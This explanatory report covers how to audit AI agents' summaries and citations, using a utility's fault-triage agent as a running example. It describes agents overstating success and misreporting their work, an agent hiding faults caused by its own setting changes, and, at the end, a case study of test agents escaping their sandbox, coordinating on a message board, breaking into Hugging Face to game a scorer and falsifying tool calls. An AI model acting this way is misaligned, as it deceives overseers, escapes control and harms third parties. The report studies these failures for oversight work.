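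Take four statements about the T-4 pump and four log entries, A to D.

| Statement | Cites | Entries that support it | Fully supported by its citations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bearing failed | A, B | A, B | Yes |
| The crew replaced it on Tuesday | C | C, D | Yes |
| The spare came from the Eastgate depot | A | D | No |
| The pump now runs normally | None | None | No |

Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations are good, so precision is 75%.

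The last two statements fail for different reasons. The one about the depot has the wrong link, but the record supports it. Nothing supports the one about the pump running normally. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues separate the two cases with a pair of matrices. Cᵢⱼ is 1 if statement i cites source j, and Fᵢⱼ is 1 if source j supports statement i. Then

Citation accuracy = Σ CᵢⱼFᵢⱼ ÷ Σ Cᵢⱼ
Citation thoroughness = Σ CᵢⱼFᵢⱼ ÷ Σ Fᵢⱼ

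Accuracy is 3/4, the same as precision. Thoroughness is 3/5, because the record contains five supporting pairs and the agent cited three of them. A row of all zeros in F marks an unsupported statement, and one in four statements here is unsupported. The engineer can repair the depot link in a minute, but she should doubt the claim that the pump runs normally.

### How well current systems cite

In the early benchmark, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), human judges put citation recall at 68.7% for Perplexity, 67.6% for NeevaAI, 58.7% for Bing Chat and 11.1% for YouChat, an average of 51.5%. Citation precision averaged 74.5%. SourceCheckup, a later evaluation in medicine, tested whether sources supported the individual statements in chatbots' answers. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports its finding that valid links did not ensure full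 support, even when the model could look up sources.

In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine tools and had GPT-5 judge about 80,000 pairs of statements and sources. Among the five "deep research" tools, which search the web in many steps and write long cited reports, citation accuracy ranged from 50.3% for Gemini to 79.1% for GPT-5. The share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5 to 97.5% for Perplexity. These figures are rough, because the judge's verdicts correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62 on 100 pairs) and the paper gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3% in the text but 50.3% in the table.

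Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models on research questions in 2026. For the 11 frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the specific facts only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time. A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that the claim is true.

Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 reduced factual support from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links remained valid and relevant. The test may exaggerate the failures, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested. Still, the utility's agent reads thousands of items before it writes a page, so its work more closely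 resembles the test with a limit of 150 calls.

Hirsch and colleagues looked for the step that introduces errors. They ran three leading open-source systems on 20 research tasks and measured recall of 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. They then traced each bad sentence back through the agents that had handled it and checked each agent's output against its inputs. In AI-Q, the agent that combined several documents into notes made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences, compared with 3.8% of snippets taken from one document.

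One possible remedy is to give AI-Q's final writer the snippets instead of the combined notes. With this change, in a larger test of 50 tasks, precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%, with no significant change in report quality. The standard errors on recall are about four points, so that gain could be partly chance. An instruction not to use uncited information helped recall about as much. The utility can easily make both changes by having its agent write from the original tickets and leave out anything it cannot link to a record.

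Scores from different tests are hard to compare. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The utility would learn more by scoring 100 sentences from its own agent's summaries.

### Whether the cited source produced the claim

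A citation can be correct even if the model never used the source. The model may write an answer from memory and then attach a passage that happens to agree, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. They call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced it. The last condition is the hardest to test because a faithful citation and a post-rationalized one can look identical.

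One experiment tested whether models cite the passages they relied on. It added a short phrase from a model's answer to a passage the model had not cited, then asked the question again. A model that cites what it relied on should not switch to the altered passage. Command R+, a model trained to cite sources, cited the altered passage in up to 57% of cases. But the experiment had no control to show how often the model would have cited that passage without the added phrase.

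Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, give an example in which a small open model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. When they copied four words of its answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead, although the Ledger article was still there.

Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% to 14.8% of the model's citations followed the planted words, and on a fourth set 2.9% did. The control mattered most when the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for something else. The model cited that passage in 100% of cases with nothing planted and in 79% to 90% of cases with the words planted, so the high rate is not evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

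They also tested three agents that other groups had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, although the experiment could have missed a difference smaller than about seven percentage points. All four models are small, so the rates may not apply to the model a utility would use.

The engineer doesn't need a faithful citation to check whether the pump's bearing failed. She only needs to see whether the crew's note supports the claim. Faithfulness matters when she wants to know why the agent wrote "weather", or whether its next summary is likely to be right. If the agent writes "weather" out of habit and then finds a storm report to cite, it will be wrong in weeks without storms.

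She can test this in two ways. If the transcript shows that the agent wrote the sentence without first opening the storm report, the report cannot have been the source. Otherwise, she can remove the report from a copy of the week's material and have the agent write the summary again. If "weather" reappears with a different citation, the agent probably didn't depend on the first one. Because models vary from run to run, she would need to repeat this test several times, so it is worth doing only for important claims.

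### Three closed tickets and a fourth

The summary contains the claim "All pump faults at the Eastgate substation were resolved" and links it to three tickets. The engineer opens them and finds that all three are genuine, unaltered and closed, and that each describes a repair at Eastgate. But Eastgate had a fourth pump fault that week. A crew closed its ticket on Wednesday and reopened it on Thursday, when the pump began to leak again.

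Every link passes the software's tests, and the agent may have relied on all three tickets. A strict judge would object that three examples cannot prove a claim about "all", but a judge who sees only those three tickets has no sign that others exist and could easily count the sentence as fully supported.

A genuine source has misled scholars in the same way. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a short 1980 letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotics. Other authors have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 study found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. Anyone who followed the citation would have found a real letter containing roughly the sentence they expected.

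To catch the Eastgate error, the software can treat "all" like a total and require a query link for any sentence that contains "all", "none", "every" or "only". Here the query would count the Eastgate pump faults that were not closed at 15:00 on Friday. The count is one rather than zero, so the sentence is false.

The word list will miss some sentences. "Eastgate's pumps are back in order" makes nearly the same claim without any of those words.

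### Links from the record back to the report

The links so far start from a sentence in the report, so they cannot reveal a record that the report never mentions. Reverse links start from the records and connect each one either to its place in the report or to a stated reason for leaving it out. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measure something close to this when they look for sources that a tool listed but never cited, which appear as empty columns in the citation matrix. YouChat's deep-research tool listed an average of 57 sources per answer and left 66% of them uncited.

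At the utility, a program outside the agent's control can build most of the reverse links from the forward ones. The agent supplies reasons for the rest, and the program checks that the groups together contain as many items as the log.

| Place in the summary, or reason for leaving the item out | Items |
|---|---|
| Linked from a sentence about the item | 62 |
| Counted in a total; routine, vegetation | 1,340 |
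| Counted in a total; routine, other causes | 8,060 |
| Duplicate of another item | 400 |
| Test signal | 130 |
| No place and no reason | 8 |
| Total | 10,000 |

The eight unexplained items need attention first. The 120 recloser reports are in the vegetation group, which may hold about 1,220 items in a normal week, so the engineer has a reason to look there. The program should distinguish items that a sentence counts from items that it links to, because otherwise a sentence such as "The agent handled 10,000 reports" would make every item seem accounted for. For the same reason, the program can list items that are about a sentence's subject but aren't linked from it. For the sentence about Eastgate's pumps, that list contains only the reopened ticket.

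The agent can give a false reason, such as "vegetation". Requiring a reason still helps the engineer, because the agent can no longer just leave the reclosers out. It has to attach a specific reason to each of the 120 reports, and she can compare any of those reasons with the crew's note.

Computing costs are small. If the agent wrote 20 words for each of the 9,938 items that lack their own sentence, it would produce about 270,000 tokens, the word fragments providers charge for. That would cost about $4 a week at an assumed $15 per million tokens. Choosing from a fixed list of reasons would cost almost nothing, because the agent already assigns a code when it closes a ticket.

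People's time is the main constraint. At ten seconds each, reading 9,938 reasons would take almost 28 hours, so nobody will do it every week. Reading six group totals takes a minute, and reviewing eight unexplained items at five minutes each takes another 40. Someone also has to maintain the list of reasons and keep "other" from becoming the largest group.

The utility can reduce the work by asking for written reasons only where an omission could do serious harm. It might require them for any fault that cut off more than 500 customers, any ticket a crew reopened and any item involving equipment whose settings the agent changed. The gateway's log identifies that equipment, so the agent doesn't decide which items need an explanation.

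## Checking a report, and checking what was never reported

The engineer now has the agent's summary, the links supporting its sentences and a sealed log. She should check them in a fixed order, because each step relies on the one before. A link to a log entry is weak evidence if somebody has rewritten the log, and a random sample can't include an item that is missing from the list she samples.

### Comparing the log heads

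She first fetches the latest log head directly from the witness and compares it with the head quoted in the summary. This one comparison covers the whole week because the witness has already checked each head against the earlier ones, as transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* describes.

| What she finds | What it means |
|---|---|
| Same number of entries, same root | This is the log the witness saw |
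| More entries, and a valid consistency proof | The log has only grown |
| Same number of entries, different roots | Somebody rewrote or forked the log |
| More entries, but no valid consistency proof | Somebody changed earlier entries |
| Fewer entries than the witness's head | Entries have disappeared, perhaps because an administrator restored an old backup |
| A scheduled head is missing | The log server or the witness was offline, or the operator held the head back |

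*tlog checkpoint*, a specification for log heads, forbids conflicting signed heads. If the engineer finds two that conflict, she should save both as evidence before anyone repairs the server. She can continue with the write-once copy if its entries match the witness's head.

She can notice a missing head only if she knows when to expect one. Mih (2026) proposes in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* that whoever runs a log declare how often it will issue heads. If the log issues one every hour, the witness should hold 168 for the week.

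If the utility uses several witnesses, she can require signatures from a minimum number of them, as *tlog cosignature* suggests. A contributor to the Sigsum mailing list points out that a fork could still go unnoticed if two readers trust entirely different witnesses. The engineer and the regulator should therefore both trust at least one of the same witnesses.

### Finding gaps and reconciling counts

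The log can match the witness's copy and still be incomplete, so the engineer looks for missing command numbers, minutes without the recorder's regular entry, and test commands that don't appear in the log. Then she compares the number of fault reports in the log with counts from the systems that sent them.

| Source | Sent, by its own count | In the log |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 7,310 | 7,310 |
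| Line crews | 640 | 640 |
| Customer calls | 2,062 | 2,050 |
| Total | 10,012 | 10,000 |

She matches the call numbers to find out which twelve calls are missing, because their pattern suggests a cause. If they are consecutive and come from a nine-minute period on Wednesday, a connection probably failed. If they are spread over the week and all about the same reclosers, that would suggest something removed them selectively. Either way, she adds them to the material she checks.

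Financial auditors take this step before they select anything to examine. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US public companies. Its *Audit Focus* on journal entries, the individual postings in a company's accounts, tells auditors to test whether the list of entries is accurate and complete. PCAOB staff commonly find that auditors of smaller companies have failed to test completeness.

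### Splitting the summary into claims

One sentence can contain several claims. "Crews replaced the T-4 bearing on Tuesday and the pump now runs normally" contains three: the replacement, the day and the pump's present condition. The engineer opens the source for each. She rarely needs outside knowledge, because an agent's false claims about its own work can be checked against its tool records, as *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes.

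The best guide to what she may find comes from software development. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared agents' reports with records of real programming sessions. They first sorted 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported.

| Type of error | Share of claims | Example | What the engineer should compare |
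|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the changes to the wrong repository | The result someone asked for and the state of the equipment |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending tasks when the folder held ten | The number or verdict and the original output |
| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for silence without a test that isolated it | The stated cause and the other possible causes |
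| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new version "deployed and healthy" when the health check concerned the old one | The equipment ID, version and time |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two types. They cover only errors that users noticed. To find out how common such errors are, Yang and colleagues checked a separate random sample of 435 reports. They found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 57 contained three or more.

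Many of the false claims appeared alongside real work. The 225 tests had passed, and the old version was healthy. A claim about an outcome therefore needs a link to the entry that verified that outcome, not just to any successful entry. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found reports of outcomes that no entry had verified. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files but never running them. The engineer checking the claim "the pump now runs normally" should expect a link to a pressure or flow reading taken after the repair.

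She has to decide beforehand how much proof to require. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent said that an installation command had created a file. The file had been absent before, and the command succeeded and normally creates that file, but nobody checked afterwards that it was there. The human annotators accepted the claim, while the group's automatic detector rejected it. The utility could accept such an inference for a routine ticket but require a direct reading for a change to live equipment.

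She also needs a third verdict, "unresolved", besides "supported" and "contradicted". Yang and colleagues left a claim unresolved when the records were not enough to settle it, and did not call a claim unfaithful merely because nobody had tested it.

An error in the log doesn't always make the report false, since an agent can run a flawed calculation and leave it out of the report. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), experts audited agents' reports on analytical tasks without knowing which agent had written them. Where the right decision was not to proceed, the agents were correct 17% of the time when judged by what they had executed, but 50% when judged by what their reports meant. The reports still relied on invalid evidence in an estimated 47% of these cases (interval 31% to 61%). AI judges agreed only moderately with the experts, so the utility shouldn't leave this step entirely to another model.

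### What reviewers catch with different evidence

The engineer could check a claim against the whole source, a few relevant passages, or an AI system's explanation of why the claim is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared these three methods in an experiment.

They recruited 162 people in the United States through an online platform and randomly assigned 54 to each kind of evidence. Participants judged AI-generated answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The five answers per article covered where the reported study took place, the technology used, threats to the animal, the main finding and recommended actions. The researchers had a language model write both accurate answers and plausible false ones. On average, 30% of the answers each person saw were false.

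One group received the full article. The second received the three paragraphs that a standard search method ranked as closest to the answer. The third received an explanation by a language model that had been told to justify the answer. For some false answers, the model instead explained why they were wrong, and the researchers kept those explanations.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
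|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Answers accepted as true | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| False answers caught (arithmetic) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| True answers accepted (arithmetic) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The last two rows are arithmetic from the published averages. Let h be the share of false answers that people caught and k the share of true answers they accepted. With 30% of answers false:

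Accuracy = 0.7k + 0.3h
Acceptance = 0.7k + 0.3(1 − h)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

h = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

For the AI explanation, that is (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or about 40%.

This difference is hard to see in overall accuracy, which was only five percentage points lower with the AI explanation than with the full article and did not differ significantly among the three groups. People who read AI explanations accepted nearly every answer, and they were usually right because 70% of the answers were true. Irons and colleagues also tested performance on the false answers and found it significantly worse in this group than in both others. These participants were just as confident in their judgements, and they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more (5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the full article and 4.3 for the passages).

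The kind of evidence made no significant difference to accuracy on short answers, such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the AI explanation. They were also more accurate than people with three passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, but three passages could plausibly omit part of what a summary draws on.

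The participants were members of the public with no stake in the result, and the articles were short and popular. An engineer who knows the network may be harder to mislead. The researchers also gave people only one kind of evidence at a time, and their explanations argued for a verdict. An explanation that set out the case for and against might do less harm. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) suggests that the problem isn't limited to explanations. In that study, showing people a model's two leading answers improved their accuracy when the model was right, but not meaningfully when it was wrong.

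This favors giving the utility's engineer a viewer that opens the relevant passage inside its document and hides the agent's reasoning until she has recorded her own verdict. She should read the full tickets when checking a claim about a cause or a trend.

### Searching for what the summary leaves out

Any summary omits most of the record. Across 5,115 coding sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the final report mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. When the developer later changed the agent's code, the report had omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions, so a report that omits more is hardly a warning sign. This step fails when the engineer finds an unreported entry that would have changed her decision, such as the command that shortened the trip delay.

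One place to check a report is where the agent departed from its plan. In the study, the further agents strayed from their stated plans, the more the sequence of actions in their reports resembled the plan instead of the work. If the agent planned to inspect a set of alarms but the log shows that it reset them, the engineer should read those entries herself. The study compared only broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so it doesn't show that the reports were wrong about results.

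She should also look at the equipment whose faults have increased most since last week, the tickets that crews reopened, and the items the agent left unexplained. When she searches text, she needs to use the crews' words as well as the agent's, because a search for "trip delay" will miss a note that reads "switch keeps popping".

### Sampling the unescalated remainder

These searches find only what the engineer thought to look for. To judge the remaining 9,950 items, she reads a random sample and counts the items the agent should have escalated. Lawyers use the same method, called an elusion test, on documents their searches have set aside. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation Part II* explains that the share of relevant documents in the sample approximates the share among all the documents set aside.

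She draws the sample from the sealed log, using a random number that someone other than the agent generates after 15:00 on Friday. If the agent could predict the draw, it could take special care with those items. She reads the original fault reports without the agent's cause codes, because a code such as "vegetation, routine" could influence her as the AI explanations influenced CSIRO's participants.

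Suppose she reads 300 items and finds none that the agent wrongly withheld. Veterinary scientists have the same problem when they try to show that a herd is free of disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* notes that certainty would require testing every animal with a perfect test. A clean sample can only set an upper bound on how many cases remain. If the agent wrongly withheld a share p of the items, the chance of drawing 300 with no wrongly withheld items would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 1%, or some 100 items.

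Even with a bound of 1%, her clean sample can't rule out that the agent withheld 100 important items, twice as many as the 50 items it escalated. The measure to use is recall, which Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, define as the share of relevant items that a review correctly identifies. If the agent withheld those 100 and all 50 escalated items were important, its recall would be 50 ÷ 150, or 33%.

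She may also want to know how likely the sample is to include a hidden item. If d of N items are hidden and she reads n, the chance of including at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − d, n) ÷ C(N, n) ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)ᵈ

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With N = 9,950:

| Hidden items | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
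| 1 | 3% | 9,453 |
| 20 | 46% | About 1,380 |
| 120 | 98% | About 245 |

She can still miss a hidden item when she reads it. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* adjusts the formula for tests that miss some infections. Roughly, n/N becomes s × n/N, where s is the chance that she recognises a hidden item when she reads it. If she caught 81% of them, as CSIRO's participants did with three passages, her chance of finding at least one of 20 hidden items would fall from 46% to 39%. At 40%, the rate with AI explanations, it would fall to 22%, and the upper bound after a clean sample would rise from 100 hidden items to about 250. These rates come from a different task, so they only illustrate the size of the effect.

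Reviewers can also raise false alarms. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a method that sets a cut-off in advance, so a few positive results don't automatically count as failure. At the utility, a second engineer can instead check each item the first one flags.

A sample of 300 may not expose the recloser problem, even though the table suggests it would probably include three or four of the 120 reports. Each report describes a switch that tripped when a branch touched the line, and an engineer who reads them one at a time may well agree that they were routine. The fault becomes visible only when she groups the reports by switch and compares them with the weeks before the setting change.

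A document review can have a low error rate and still miss important documents, as a patent dispute over portable fans shows. *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, a 2023 order by Favro, a court-appointed official, describes a company that set aside 590,706 documents. The company read a random sample of 2,397 of them and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. At that rate, it would have missed about 490 documents in the whole pile, though with only two cases the 95% interval runs from about 60 to 1,780. The other side then proposed one search that combined product terms with two people's names, and it found 28 documents, all relevant. The random sample had only about an 11% chance of including any of them. Favro ordered the company to review the results of a further search as well, and observed that extra searches may be worthwhile despite a low rate when the pile is large and relevant documents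 are rare.

Random sampling is therefore a good measure of how well the agent filters in general, and it can reveal kinds of mistakes nobody thought of. But a sample of 300 has a 97% chance of missing a single self-serving omission, so the utility should separately pull every record that concerns the agent's own actions, whatever the sample shows.

### Records about the agent's own actions

Auditors select entries this way when they look for fraud. The PCAOB expects them to examine specific journal entries even if the company's controls seem to work, because managers can override controls. Typical warning signs include entries made by people who don't normally make them, and entries made at the end of a period with little explanation. PCAOB staff criticise auditors who set criteria for suspicious entries and then, without a good reason, test only some of the entries that meet them.

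The agent sorted all 10,000 items, so "every record that touches the agent's actions" literally covers all of them. The useful set is the cases where the agent did more than sort, or where the facts could count against it. Under its policy, the company may replace the agent if the agent's setting changes cause outages, so any fault on equipment whose settings the agent has changed belongs in the set.

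The agent must not choose these records or write the fields that select them. If the engineer excluded everything coded "vegetation", she would exclude all 120 recloser reports. She can start from information that other people and systems maintain:

| Starting point | Where it comes from | Records to pull |
|---|---|---|
| Commands sent with the agent's credentials | Gateway log | Setting changes, restarts and blocked attempts |
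| Equipment those commands affected, and anything connected to it | Asset register and network map | All faults on that equipment since the command |
| Settings that differ from the approved ones | The controllers themselves | Changes that bypassed the gateway |
| Decisions that a person reversed | Edit history of the ticket system | Reopened tickets, corrected codes and refused approvals |
| Complaints about the agent or about automatic changes | Original calls and crew notes | Problems that no command explains |

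The search for commands has to go back further than the reporting week. The agent changed the reclosers three weeks ago, so a list of this week's commands would not include that change. A change can stay on the list until an engineer confirms that it works as intended. If the agent can start other agents, the list must also cover commands sent with their credentials. If it shares an account with control-room staff, the engineer has to include all of that account's commands until the utility separates the agent's commands from the staff's.

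In this case, the engineer finds the problem without reading any of the agent's cause codes. The gateway log contains one command that shortened the delay on 30 reclosers. The engineer looks up their IDs in the asset register, searches for them in the original fault reports, and finds 120 items. Before the change, these reclosers averaged eight reports a week. Similar reclosers that the agent did not touch show almost no increase, so weather is an unlikely explanation.

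If a busy agent produces thousands of such records, she can group them by command and start with the groups whose fault counts rose most. She should also test the definition. A colleague can make a harmless setting change through a test account that the search treats as the agent's, then check whether the change appears on the list. The random sample is a second test, because any fault in it that the agent caused and the targeted search missed shows that the definition is incomplete.

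The method works less well when the agent caused harm through advice or inaction. A crew may have followed the agent's bad suggestion without any command passing through the gateway. Complaints and crew notes may reveal this, but only if somebody connected the problem with the agent.

### Writing down the result

The engineer's note should let someone else repeat the check. It should list the log head she used, the counts she compared, a verdict on each claim and the searches she ran, including those that found nothing. For the sample, she records the random number, the items she read and how many of them the agent had wrongly withheld. If she left out records that met her criteria, she explains why.

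The wording should match the evidence. Her manager can tell how much uncertainty is left from "None of 300 sampled items was wrongly withheld; up to about 1% of the remainder could be." Someone who opened nothing could also write "Reviewed, no issues." An unexplained second sample is also a bad sign, because a reviewer who dislikes the first result can keep drawing samples until one shows no problems.

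She may ask the agent to explain a discrepancy, but its answer is another claim for her to check. The PCAOB likewise tells auditors to examine supporting evidence and not rely on inquiry alone. The recorder then adds her note to the log.

The note should also list everywhere a false statement has spread. In Yang and colleagues' case of the miscounted tasks, the agent had to correct both a saved status file and its message to the user. At the utility, the label "vegetation" may already have reached the tree-trimming contractor's work orders and the manager's monthly figures, which will stay wrong if the engineer corrects only Friday's summary.

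## A worked case: the records behind the Hugging Face break-in

The utility's engineer checks one agent's page against 10,000 items. But in the summer of 2026, investigators had to reconstruct the actions of about 1,200 agents over several days from records that some of those agents had tried to falsify.

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that the flag can't be retrieved this way in 30% to 40% of the tasks. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from each other, but the agents shared a server for installing software packages. Agents stuck on impossible tasks began leaving messages for each other on that server, and some used it to reach the internet.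 Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

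### Two investigations of one break-in

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company ran AI analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters. The daily figures come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

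| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the test environment and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Reaching the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data, keeping access and cleaning up |

More than a quarter of these actions came before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. The company could still recover these earlier actions because the agents had used an outside machine as a base and left logs there. The company later corrected its account of the duration. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half.

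The total is best read as a minimum. Hugging Face counts only the actions it could recover, and the agents had run commands with full administrator rights on the machine that held the logs, so they could have deleted entries. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the actions failed, so the total is also a poor measure of damage.

Hugging Face had to infer the agents' motive from their actions, and concluded that they wanted to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

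OpenAI connected its investigation to Hugging Face's through matching evidence. Its monitoring raised an alert on 19 July that at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own evidence. The two companies' records were independent, so these matches were strong evidence that both were investigating the same break-in.

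### OpenAI's account of the earlier warnings

OpenAI's report also lists signs of trouble that its staff or tools had picked up earlier.

| Date | What staff or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still using a board a month later |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged network probing; responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents used the package server as a message board | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
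| 4–5 July | The overloaded server failed, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator rights | OpenAI took the server offline, revoked credentials, tightened its restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the server's accounts | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The first three came before the break-in. Staff had seen the message board twice, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand its significance when testing resumed. Better records would not have fixed this, because people already had the relevant facts and didn't escalate them.

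A company's report about itself is more credible where it admits failures, as OpenAI's does. But OpenAI's report supports the investigators' findings less strongly than it may appear to. The investigators did not see it before publication or try to confirm it, but OpenAI drew partly on their work, and both reports rest on data that OpenAI held.

The two reports also differ on the Hugging Face credentials found on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues write that an agent found two working credentials that day and posted them to the board. OpenAI's report says that an agent found 14 and posted them there. These could be two discoveries or two counts of the same one. A provenance link to the message would settle the question, but the public cannot access the record it would lead to.

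### How the evidence grew

Wijk and colleagues worked with a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. The copy held about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of about 6,000 files that the agents had split up to fit the board, and about 63,000 were ordinary messages. The set of transcripts grew between visits.

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI chose them | State of the findings |
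|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or the vulnerabilities used | No confident conclusions; the full copy of the board arrived on the last day |
| 5–6 August | The same set, about 285 in all | As before | Basic categories of messages, but great uncertainty about how well the agents had coordinated |
| 15–16 August | 1,196, for a combined total of about 1,300 | Every ExploitGym transcript from 7–13 July, for the two models involved, that contained the board's address | A chronology of the agents' joint projects, and the discovery of falsified tool calls |

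The first method could find only behaviour that somebody at OpenAI already knew to look for. It would have missed an agent that helped to organise the group without using any of the listed terms. The later search assumed much less. It also fits on one line, so another person could rerun it, as the engineer reruns the query behind the pump-fault count.

The larger set let the investigators match messages to the agents that wrote and read them. Many messages made little sense alone. The first on the main board, for example, asked for an "idea" about a flaw with "no consumer", which is clear only to someone who knows the sender's task. With that context, the investigators could sort messages by project and work out who had assigned work to whom.

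The investigators found the falsified tool calls partly because they added a search specifically for tampering. An earlier search for deception had missed the calls, but follow-up work on its results turned up some examples, so the investigators ran the new search on the larger set. Even a complete record would not have been enough if they had relied on the first search alone.

The investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI moved to a new package server on 6 July. OpenAI says the move erased the messages on the previous board, but according to its technical report it preserved the old server's storage, so copies may survive.

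### Tracing 100 messages

Wijk and colleagues estimated how much they were missing by drawing random messages from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. If the transcripts were complete, they would find a match for every message.

On the second visit, 15 of the investigators' 100 sampled messages concerned the attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more carefully and found the writers of six. The first search had missed half of these, so an untraced message did not prove that a transcript was missing. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of them and, allowing for misses, estimated that the transcripts included the writers of roughly 30%. It then invited the investigators back to examine a fuller set.

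They repeated the test on the combined set of about 1,300, this time telling an AI agent to search exhaustively and try again when it failed.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset had erased that period | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
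| Found the agent that probably wrote an automated script behind the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101 because of a small inconsistency in the published report, whose text counts six messages between the first row and the last. This barely affects the two estimates. The investigators conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of that activity.

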